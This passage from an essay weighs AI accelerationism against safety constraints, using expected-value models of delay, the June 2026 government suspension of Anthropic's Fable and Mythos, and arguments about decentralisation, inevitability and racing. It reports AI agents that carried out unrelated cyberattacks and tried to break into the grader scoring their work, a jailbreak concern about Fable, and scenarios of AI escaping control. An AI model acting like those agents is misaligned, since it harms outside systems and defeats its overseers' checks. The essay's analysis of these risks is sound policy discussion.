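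| Give everyone 1,400 more years | 87 billion life-years | 11.5 trillion life-years | 0.76 points |

Car crashes are one of Andreessen's examples of what AI could fix. They kill about 1.2 million people a year. If ending them a year later lowered the risk of human extinction by about one in seven thousand, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost.

The last two rows count years of life instead of lives. Most people who die in a given year are old or ill, so an AI that only cured what was killing them might give them about ten more years. The average living person would lose about forty years to extinction, so the threshold drops to 0.19 points. But if AI could also reverse ageing, an 80-year-old who died would lose as many future years as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.76. Andreessen's claim is much stronger for an AI that reverses ageing than for one that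 only cures diseases.

A slow roll-out changes the number of deaths caused by a delay less than one might expect. If the world needed ten years to adopt the new cures, a year's delay would push each step back by a year, and the extra deaths would still add up to about one year's worth. Whether AI is the bottleneck matters more. New drugs have to go through long clinical trials, and if the trials take just as long either way, getting AI a year sooner would bring the cures forward by less than a year.

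Two assumptions favour speed. The first is that delay makes AI no safer, in which case the 62 million deaths (or however many AI would have prevented) are a pure loss. The second is that an AI disaster would fall short of extinction. The calculation favours caution so strongly only because extinction kills everybody. A disaster that killed 1% of humanity would kill 82 million people. To justify a year's delay of an AI that would end all death, the delay would have to cut the chance of such a disaster by 76 percentage points. Someone who believes that AI could cause terrible accidents but could not wipe out humanity has much less reason to slow it down, at least if its benefits are anything like as large as Andreessen hopes.

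### Counting people who do not exist yet

The reasoning so far counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and giving those lives any weight makes the threshold much lower.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins with a claim an accelerationist might make, that every second of delay in settling the stars wastes an enormous number of possible lives. Our local group of galaxy clusters, the Virgo Supercluster, contains roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom estimated that if computers built around these stars could run human minds, each second of delay would lose about 10^29 potential lives. With only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives a second.

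But he concluded that we should not accelerate. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Someone who wants to maximise the total happiness of everyone who will ever live should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. For living people, the most generous version of the break-even sum gives an equivalent delay of about sixteen months.

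This result depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that, and think we should improve the lives of people who exist but have no duty to create more happy people. The result also assumes that survivors would fill the galaxies with lives worth living. Bostrom's argument supports delay only if the delay lowers the risk of extinction. If humanity faced, say, a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself in some other way, and AI could remove that danger, then waiting would also add to the risk of extinction.

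In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of deploying AGI against the risk of waiting. In this model, humanity should wait until another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AGI by no more than the yearly risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even larger risk, because they could die of old age while waiting. If such people run the AI companies, they will want to launch sooner than humanity as a whole should.

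### Wealth is a weaker reason than health

Andreessen writes far more about abundance than about medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examined how much risk abundance can justify. He asked how long society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his example, society can switch the AI off at any time, which ends the danger, and keep the wealth it has gained.

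Jones's rule is to continue as long as

value of a year of life / a year's consumption < growth rate / yearly risk.

With his numbers, the right-hand side is 10% / 1% = 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, which means that people value a year of life at about six times what they spend in a year. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on a parameter, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. At higher values of γ, each doubling adds less than the one before.

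| γ | Years with the AI on | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

For the same AI with the same dangers, a society with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while one with γ = 3 would accept hardly any risk. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 3, so the choice of γ matters a great deal. The yearly risk matters just as much, because if it exceeds about 1.7%, the right-hand side falls below 6 and society should never turn the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

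At γ = 2, well-being in this model also has a ceiling only a sixth above its present level. Even infinite wealth would then justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, and at γ = 3 about one in thirteen. People who already have enough to eat and somewhere to live would lose far more by dying than they could gain by getting richer. Andreessen's pencils and thousandfold energy are therefore weak reasons for them to run a serious risk, though the very poor have much more to gain.

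Bostrom notes that once Jones assumes that AI can reduce ordinary mortality, society should tolerate much more risk. This makes sense because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money. If we simply count life-years, a treatment that doubled everyone's remaining life would be worth a one-off risk of death of up to 50%.

Jones's basic model leaves out a possible benefit of delay, which is that researchers could make the AI safer in the meantime. In the model, the risk per year is fixed, and society can only use the AI or stop using it.

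### Bostrom's case for launching soon

The strongest support for speed comes from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than almost any other to spread the fear of AI catastrophe. In his 2026 paper he sets future generations aside and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

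His first model offers only two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live for another 1,400 years or so. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

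(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Most people would refuse a 97% chance of death. The average lifespan is high only because the 3% who survived would live for so long. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, although the average outcome equals the life they have left. The figure also depends on "never" being the only alternative. Someone who could wait ten years for a much safer operation would be foolish to have the dangerous one today.

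Bostrom therefore turns to models of how long to wait when safety work reduces the risk over time. The next table gives the best waiting times if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to those of the row above it.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
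| People discount the future by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years gradually lose value | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These waits are short for such large dangers. With the assumptions in the last row and a starting risk of 20% or more, society would launch when the chance of killing everyone was still between 18% and 22%. If faster safety work removed half of the remaining risk each year, society would wait about two to four years and launch at a risk of about 4%. If safety work achieved nothing, the best choice would be to launch immediately or, at very high risks, never.

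### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's short waits result largely from one simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that everyone, whatever their age, has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but the true number is 62 million because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

The effect is easy to see in the version that counts all years equally, where it pays to keep waiting as long as

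*r* × *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

Here *P* is the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The left side is how much another year would reduce the risk. The right side is the share of people who would die while waiting, excluding those the launch would have killed anyway, less a small amount for deaths that would happen even after a successful launch. This is a more exact version of the earlier break-even calculation.

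At a risk of 20% and Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. At the actual death rate of 0.76%, a reduction of about 0.5 points would be enough, and the best wait would grow from eight months to about eleven years. The death rate would rise as the present population aged, but even at 1% the best wait would be between eight and nine years.

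Even after the correction, launching immediately is still best if the initial risk is only 5% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. At a 20% risk, the corrected wait is only a little over two years if people discount the future by 3% a year and expect life after AI to be twice as good. But in that case the wait is short largely because people are impatient for a better life, so it can't be used to argue that deaths make delay unacceptable.

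### Pausing at the end

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development of superintelligence followed by a pause before release. He expects safety work to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can test the finished system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, safety work progresses slowly for five years before the system is ready. The best plan is then to delay release by a further nine months if the starting risk is 20%, about 16 months if it is 50%, and nearly six years if it is 99%.

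In another version, tests give some information about how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. People were better off with the tests in every scenario Bostrom tried, although testing delayed the launch in some and brought it forward in others. These results are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration", since the most sophisticated argument for speed includes two safety constraints, a deliberate pause and tests that can stop a release.

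The models also assume that people would keep wanting more life for centuries. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete after about seventy years, so that more years add little. On that view, the best launch date would be much later, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose a great deal. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. As evidence, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

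Interests differ even among people now alive. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably accept a 20% risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. Unlike a surgical patient, nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, so the comparison with surgery is misleading in this respect. Bostrom replies, correctly, that we can work out what would serve people's interests without settling who should decide. But a handful of companies may be making the decision, and his models don't establish that they have the right to make it.

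Readers also criticized *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for leaving out future generations. In the online discussion, one argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. A 3% chance of success would have been enough in the launch-or-never model, and if our ancestors had taken such a bet, we would probably not be here. Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but one that deserves its own analysis. He also states in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy.

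In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is worried for himself as well as for future generations. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### How much safety a year buys

All of these calculations depend on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. Estimates of the risk itself range from almost nothing to near certainty. Someone who puts it at 0.5% cannot justify a year's delay of an AI that would end all death, even if the delay removed the risk completely. At 20%, a modest reduction in the risk would be enough to justify the delay.

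Some people who think the risk is high also believe that a short delay would not be enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in Lifland's reading expects a shorter slowdown within the United States to be sufficient. If Lifland is right, each year of delay would achieve less, but delay could still be worthwhile. If ten years of work lowered the risk from 25% to 1%, for example, the average reduction would be 2.4 percentage points a year, more than three times the break-even figure. The later years would probably achieve less than the early ones, and at some point another year of delay would no longer save enough lives to justify those lost.

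Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a delay could achieve nothing or make matters worse. Governments might pause too early, before researchers have a dangerous system to study, and find no support for a second pause when it would help. The work might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Or a temporary ban might become permanent and the cures might never come. If any of these raised the risk of extinction, that added risk would come on top of the deaths during the delay.

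The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on what is delayed. If a developer spends a month testing a new model before releasing it, doctors and scientists can keep using the previous one, so the only lives lost are those that the new model would have saved and the old one could not. Even if the new model were going to end all death, a month's delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points.

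## The arguments from decentralisation and inevitability

Someone could reject Verdon's physics and Andreessen's claims about lost lives and still oppose most safety constraints. They might think that nobody could control AI without gathering more power than anyone should hold, or that holding back is futile because a competitor will soon build whatever one developer declines to build.

### The case against central control

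Verdon gave his fullest version of the first argument to Hsu in June 2026, the same week the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models. Hsu began by saying that if a country as small as Singapore kept building AI while everyone else stopped, it would win, so a lasting ban would have to cover the whole world. Verdon added that the ban would have to reach "every ounce of compute", including computers people build in their basements, and that governments would have to outlaw whole branches of knowledge.

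He then asked who would end up running such a system. Power attracts people who want it for themselves and are good at exploiting the decency of others. Verdon thinks Anthropic's Dario Amodei is a good person, but somebody worse could take over his company and inherit the most powerful tool in the world. A centralised system falls as soon as the wrong person takes control of it, but if many groups hold power, the others can outgrow the one that goes bad.

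Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in ability between AI systems, because an AI far ahead of the rest could predict its rivals well enough to control them. He expects countries that each have one supreme AI to fight large wars, and thinks that widely spread, roughly equal systems would remove the incentive. So he urges people to contribute to open-source projects and join smaller laboratories. Bad actors would get some of those systems, and his remedy is better AI to protect the computers and living things they might attack.

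Other founders make similar arguments. George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, started a second firm, tiny corp, to "commoditize the petaflop", which means making computers that perform a million billion calculations a second affordable for ordinary buyers. In an August 2023 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said he expected many AIs with different aims to compete rather than unite against humanity. Yudkowsky thought that very capable machines could make a deal with one another that excluded humans. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta released its Llama models as open weights, wrote in July 2024 that when AI is widespread, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors".

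Zuckerberg's argument is hard to reconcile with Verdon's. Zuckerberg relies on governments having far more computing power than criminals who run the same model, while Verdon wants to narrow that gap so that citizens can resist governments. Narrowing the gap enough to protect citizens from the state would also make it harder for the state to stop a well-equipped criminal. Open weights do little to narrow the gap anyway, since whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies.

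Christian Catalini also argues for open AI in *Intelligence wants to be free*, but with more doubts. He worked on Libra, Facebook's failed digital currency, and says its creators were naive about decentralisation. He warns that rebel alliances are hard to organise and that their members often rely on faith in openness where they need an argument.

People who want to slow AI down share much of the fear of concentrated power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if only a handful of superintelligent systems exist, they will in effect control everything, including armies and the information people see. He concludes that countries should verify one another's AI hardware and decide democratically what values the systems have. Verdon's suspicion of the laboratories also has some basis. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points to an essay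 in which Amodei, while stressing his uncertainty, imagines an economy where AI systems decide how to distribute resources to humans. The post compares this to parents rewarding their children.

### How much a regulator would have to watch

At present, training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and enormous amounts of electricity, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore watch the largest data centres and leave home computers alone, including those in basements like the one in Verdon's example.

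His picture becomes more accurate over time, however. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number to a third of its previous level each year. After five years it would take about 410 chips. If the number fell to a sixth each year, it would take about 13. A regulator who wanted to prevent that ability forever would eventually have to inspect small offices and then homes. Watching data centres can therefore provide some years to prepare defences, but a permanent ban would need something close to the surveillance Verdon describes.

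Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is right. He argues that because little information reaches the people at the top, they should send few orders back down, much as the American central bank steers an economy with a single choice. A cap on the computing power used to train any one model would also be a single number, and it would restrict very few companies.

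An unregulated market also seems unlikely to produce many equal AIs. Training costs so much that a few companies dominate the frontier, and if AI speeds up AI research, the leader might pull further ahead. Someone who fears a dominant AI above all has some reason to support limits on the leader. Even a balance of power would not guarantee peace, since Europe's great powers went to war in 1914 despite having one.

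### Software flaws and pathogens

If everyone has the same AI, defenders have it too. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can prevent or repair damage compared with how quickly attackers can cause it.

In software, defenders have advantages. A company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one patch can protect every copy of a program. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's Mythos can work out how to exploit flaws, which saves hackers a great deal of time, but it had also found thousands of vulnerabilities by June 2026, which helps defenders when the software's owners repair them.

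The weak point is the time between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw that WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, later exploited. Two months after the patch, WannaCry still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, because many computers had not received it. If AI lets attackers move in hours while hospitals take months, releasing a model to everyone on the same day favours the attackers. Giving it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, gives them time to fix flaws before attackers get the model. Delaying wider release in this way is a safety constraint, though a mild one.

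Defenders are in a much worse position against pathogens, because nobody can send a patch to eight billion human bodies. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first Western regulator approved a vaccine in December, which was exceptionally fast. If a new virus started with 100 infections and the total doubled every week, it would have infected about two million people by day 100. If nothing slowed it, it would run out of people to infect after about six months, long before a vaccine developed at the speed of 2020 was ready. Better air filters and stockpiled masks would help against many different viruses, but they have to be paid for and put in place years in advance.

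So far, the difficulty of laboratory work has helped protect people from biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet it tried and failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. An AI that supplied the missing expertise would weaken this protection. If a billion people had such an AI, and one person in 100 million wanted to start a pandemic, about ten of them would have help doing it. Honest users could not offset the danger from those ten merely by outnumbering them.

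Verdon objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because, he argues, weapons only destroy, whereas intelligence mostly creates order. That is true of AI as a whole, but it does not follow that everyone should have every ability an AI could have. A developer could release a model's coding skills widely while removing detailed knowledge of how to make viruses deadlier. However, a mistake about open weights is permanent. Jack Clark (2026) makes this point in *Import AI 443* about agents, AI systems that act on their own. He writes that once open-weight models can run them, the ability to control them through companies' own platforms "drops to zero". His claim is correct, although he co-founded Anthropic, which sells access through such a platform.

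Decentralisation is therefore a better policy for AI that finds software flaws, provided defenders get a head start, than for AI that can design pathogens. Vitalik Buterin draws a similar distinction in d/acc, and he and Verdon debated it on a podcast featured in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

### Fable, Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In June 2026 an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone gave accelerationists a real example of the central control they fear.

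On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find software flaws and distribute patches. The order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise a mandatory licence for new AI models.

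The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reported that the earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access and that some in the industry wanted 14. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the signed order as voluntary in form but noted how much lasting machinery it created.

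The voluntary approach lasted ten days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to selected users. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary on June 11 to warn that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors.

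The next evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic said it had the government's explicit approval.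 According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an official said the government had run its own tests, but cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

In late June, officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for these and future models. The Reuters report *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) says the department kept the right to reimpose a licence. *Fable's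 Return and Fallout* calls the episode the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model.

Much of this supports Verdon. A government used one unpublished letter to remove a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use, and then chose which organisations it trusted enough to have it back. It did not need to monitor what people ran at home, because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

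Verdon's own explanation holds up less well, because access to a second company's powerful model was soon restricted too. He told Hsu that power over AI was too concentrated, and that if OpenAI and xAI had also had models in Mythos's class, "we wouldn't be having this conversation". Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners.

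The episode is also poor evidence against regulation as such. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that the department probably relied on a 2018 export law that lets it privately notify a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The article adds that without wider safety rules for AI, officials may have no tool except secret letters to individual companies. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and public standards. A company could then challenge a decision by showing that it met the standards, and a rival's phone call would count for less. Verdon, who said in the same interview that he broadly supported the administration's AI policy, would rather have no regulation for now. But there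 was hardly any federal regulation of AI in June 2026, and officials still took control when they became alarmed.

### The claim that restraint is futile

The clearest statement of the argument from inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argues that any barriers people put in the stream's way only delay its arrival at the bottom.

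The essay's main evidence is that separate inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay infers that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. Civilisations with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions, such as the irrigation, street grids and tax officials that the Spanish found among the Aztecs. On this view, somebody will take the next step once the prerequisites exist, so a developer who refuses only changes who takes it.

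The essay aims this argument at people who hope that AI will assist human workers and never replace them. The argument is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but it is biased because it starts from things that people did invent. When two people build a telephone, their patent filings record it, but there would be very little record of a hundred laboratories deciding against an experiment.

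The claim that AI is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the fear of central control, because if it is true, even a world government could not stop AI. An accelerationist can answer that such a government might be strong enough to oppress people but too weak to find every secret laboratory. That is a coherent reason to oppose a permanent worldwide ban, but it has little bearing on a delay of a few months, which Barnett and colleagues accept may be possible.

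They therefore still need to show that sooner is better. The essay cites longer lives, material abundance and relief from pain. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts that technology largely determines what a society is like, but complains that this part of the essay lists possibilities without arguing for them. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", but if engineers at Mechanize can speed up automation, people elsewhere can presumably delay it.

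Who builds a technology may also matter a great deal. The United States developed electronic locks for its nuclear weapons so that a rogue officer could not fire them. The bomb still existed, but the locks made it less likely to go off by mistake. An AI developer can likewise choose how much to test a model and whether to publish its weights. Some safety-minded people use inevitability as a reason to build frontier models themselves, so the premise does not lead only to accelerationism.

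### Technologies that people have held back

History contains several technologies that governments restrained for decades.

| Technology | Restraint | How long it has lasted | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997 | Nearly 30 years | No confirmed human birth, though Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018 |
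| Nuclear power | American regulators approved no new reactors from 1979 to 2011 | 33 years, in one country | France and others kept building |
| Biological weapons | A treaty banning them took effect in 1975 | About 50 years, with serious breaches | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Supersonic airliners | The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 | More than 50 years, until President Trump ordered the ban's repeal in 2025 | Concorde crossed the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003 |

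Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas also produce electricity, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The same reasoning applies to supersonic flight, since ordinary jets make the same journeys in a few more hours and burn much less fuel. It is harder to explain the rejection of biological weapons by weak demand, but generals disliked them because they act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. None of these technologies offered the quick and enormous profits that investors expect from AI, so the cases give little support to a permanent ban on AI.

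These cases better support the claim that a technology can be delayed. Even 30 years without human cloning, which Barnett and colleagues dismiss as a single generation, is far longer than most proposals for pacing AI would require. Delay can do harm, as the deaths from coal pollution show.

The essay treats nuclear weapons as the best test, because they have no substitute and many countries wanted them. Yet this example also counts against strong inevitability. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but more than 60 years later only nine do. Treaties and alliances helped limit the spread, and so did the difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium, which takes large plants that inspectors can find. By contrast, the American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within a few years, because anyone could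 copy the software over the internet.

Training a frontier AI model depends on scarce chips and large data centres, much as building a nuclear bomb depends on scarce material and large plants. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can copy and share them as they do encryption software. Restraint is therefore most likely to work before release, when most safety constraints apply.

### If China will not stop

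Many American founders and investors argue that an American slowdown wouldn't stop dangerous AI and would hand control of it to China's authoritarian government. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the advertisement alongside Andreessen's claim that Chinese dominance is "the single greatest risk of AI". Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that even if the two countries agreed to pause, they would secretly carry on because there is "too much upside".

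The Soviet weapons programme is a strong precedent for that suspicion. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, kept thousands of scientists working on the weapons and in 1979 accidentally released anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. But the treaty had no inspections, and a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, which can fit inside an ordinary factory. Satellites can usually spot such a data centre, at least until better training methods make smaller ones sufficient.

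The programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026), who says he generally despises the Chinese Communist Party, argues that control over AI is as much in the party's interest as in everyone else's. Because an AI that escaped human control would threaten both Beijing and Washington, both governments have a reason to want a workable agreement, though each would still be tempted to cheat if it believed that it alone could control the AI.

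China may also depend on American progress. On one common account, American laboratories advance the frontier, while Chinese laboratories train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and release the results as open weights. If so, mtslive points out in *America First*, "race" is a misleading word. An American pause might then slow China down too, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. The effect would be weaker the more original research Chinese laboratories do, and a long pause would give them time to catch up with American ones and overtake them.

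Competition between companies poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Continuations, a blog that favours a negotiated pause, argues that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground, although all of them would gain if they slowed down together. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who said he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers share safety standards. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. If competitors slow down together, a developer that stops for safety would no longer simply lose its place to a less careful one.

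## The case for constraints, and the positions in between

Trial and error made air travel safer. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue and engineers built safer planes. Supporters of safety constraints fear that some AI failures would instead cause an unrecoverable loss, such as human extinction. Their case holds even if only a few failures are like this, as long as nobody can identify them in advance.

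### Risk, consent and competition

Dario Amodei, whose own company builds frontier models, made the best-known recent version of the argument for constraints in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). He described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small and nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

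Accelerationists can fairly reply that this was trial and error working as it should, since a minor failure showed developers what to fix. They can add that even the disaster Amodei imagines would leave people alive to repair the damage. Amodei answers that repairs take time and that AI now helps to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, developers who once had a year to fix a fault before the next big jump in ability would have about six months.

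The evidence for the rest of this argument is thinner. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It found that much less is understood about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be, but it still recommended some preparation.

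Opponents of unrestrained development also object that a careless developer endangers people who never agreed to it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog called this playing "Russian roulette with everyone's lives". A founder whose AI might kill everyone runs the same risk of death as a farmer in Kenya, but only the founder becomes a billionaire if it goes well. Andreessen would reply that the public gets most of the benefits, and that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. If people would die either way, the lack of consent doesn't by itself favor either choice. Most legal systems, however, treat endangering people differently from withholding a benefit. They let a chemist decline to develop a drug, but not test one on strangers without their consent.

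Competition makes it hard for a developer to act on these worries. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) warns that market pressure and debt could drive the two leading companies forward whatever the danger. This can happen even when both companies see the risk. Suppose they compete for profits of 100. They get 50 each if both race or both slow down, but if only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each company that races also adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both companies 1,000 each.

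| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 50 | −10 |
| Company races | 70 | 10 |

The figures are what the company can expect on average. Racing yields more whatever the rival does, so both race and get 10 each. If both slowed down, they would get 50 each, so a rule binding both would leave them better off. If racing added more than four percentage points of risk, each company would have reason to slow down alone. But a founder who thinks the risk is zero will race anyway, and at lower levels of risk that is enough to keep a worried rival racing too.

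### What accelerationists deny

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the first premise. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Weeks earlier, Huang had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, because AI could do enormous damage without ending the world, and his forecast doesn't cover the years after 2030.

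Huang also denies that safety and speed conflict. *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, a Korean news article by 정 (2026), reports that he called safety an engineering problem at a conference in San Francisco. Huang said that companies could manage the risks with enough testing and should not release a product until they had confirmed it was safe. He saw no need for new laws because, in his view, the market already restrains companies.

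This is already a safety constraint, and a fairly strict one if companies follow it, but it applies only to release. The agents in the OpenAI incident attacked outside targets while a grader was evaluating their work, and withholding a product from customers can't prevent that sort of damage. In trusting the market, Huang also assumes that a company pays for the harm it causes, which is least true of the worst harms.

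Verdon objects mainly to the remedy. He could accept everything Amodei says about the agents and still think that a government able to stop them would be more dangerous.

### Buterin's d/acc

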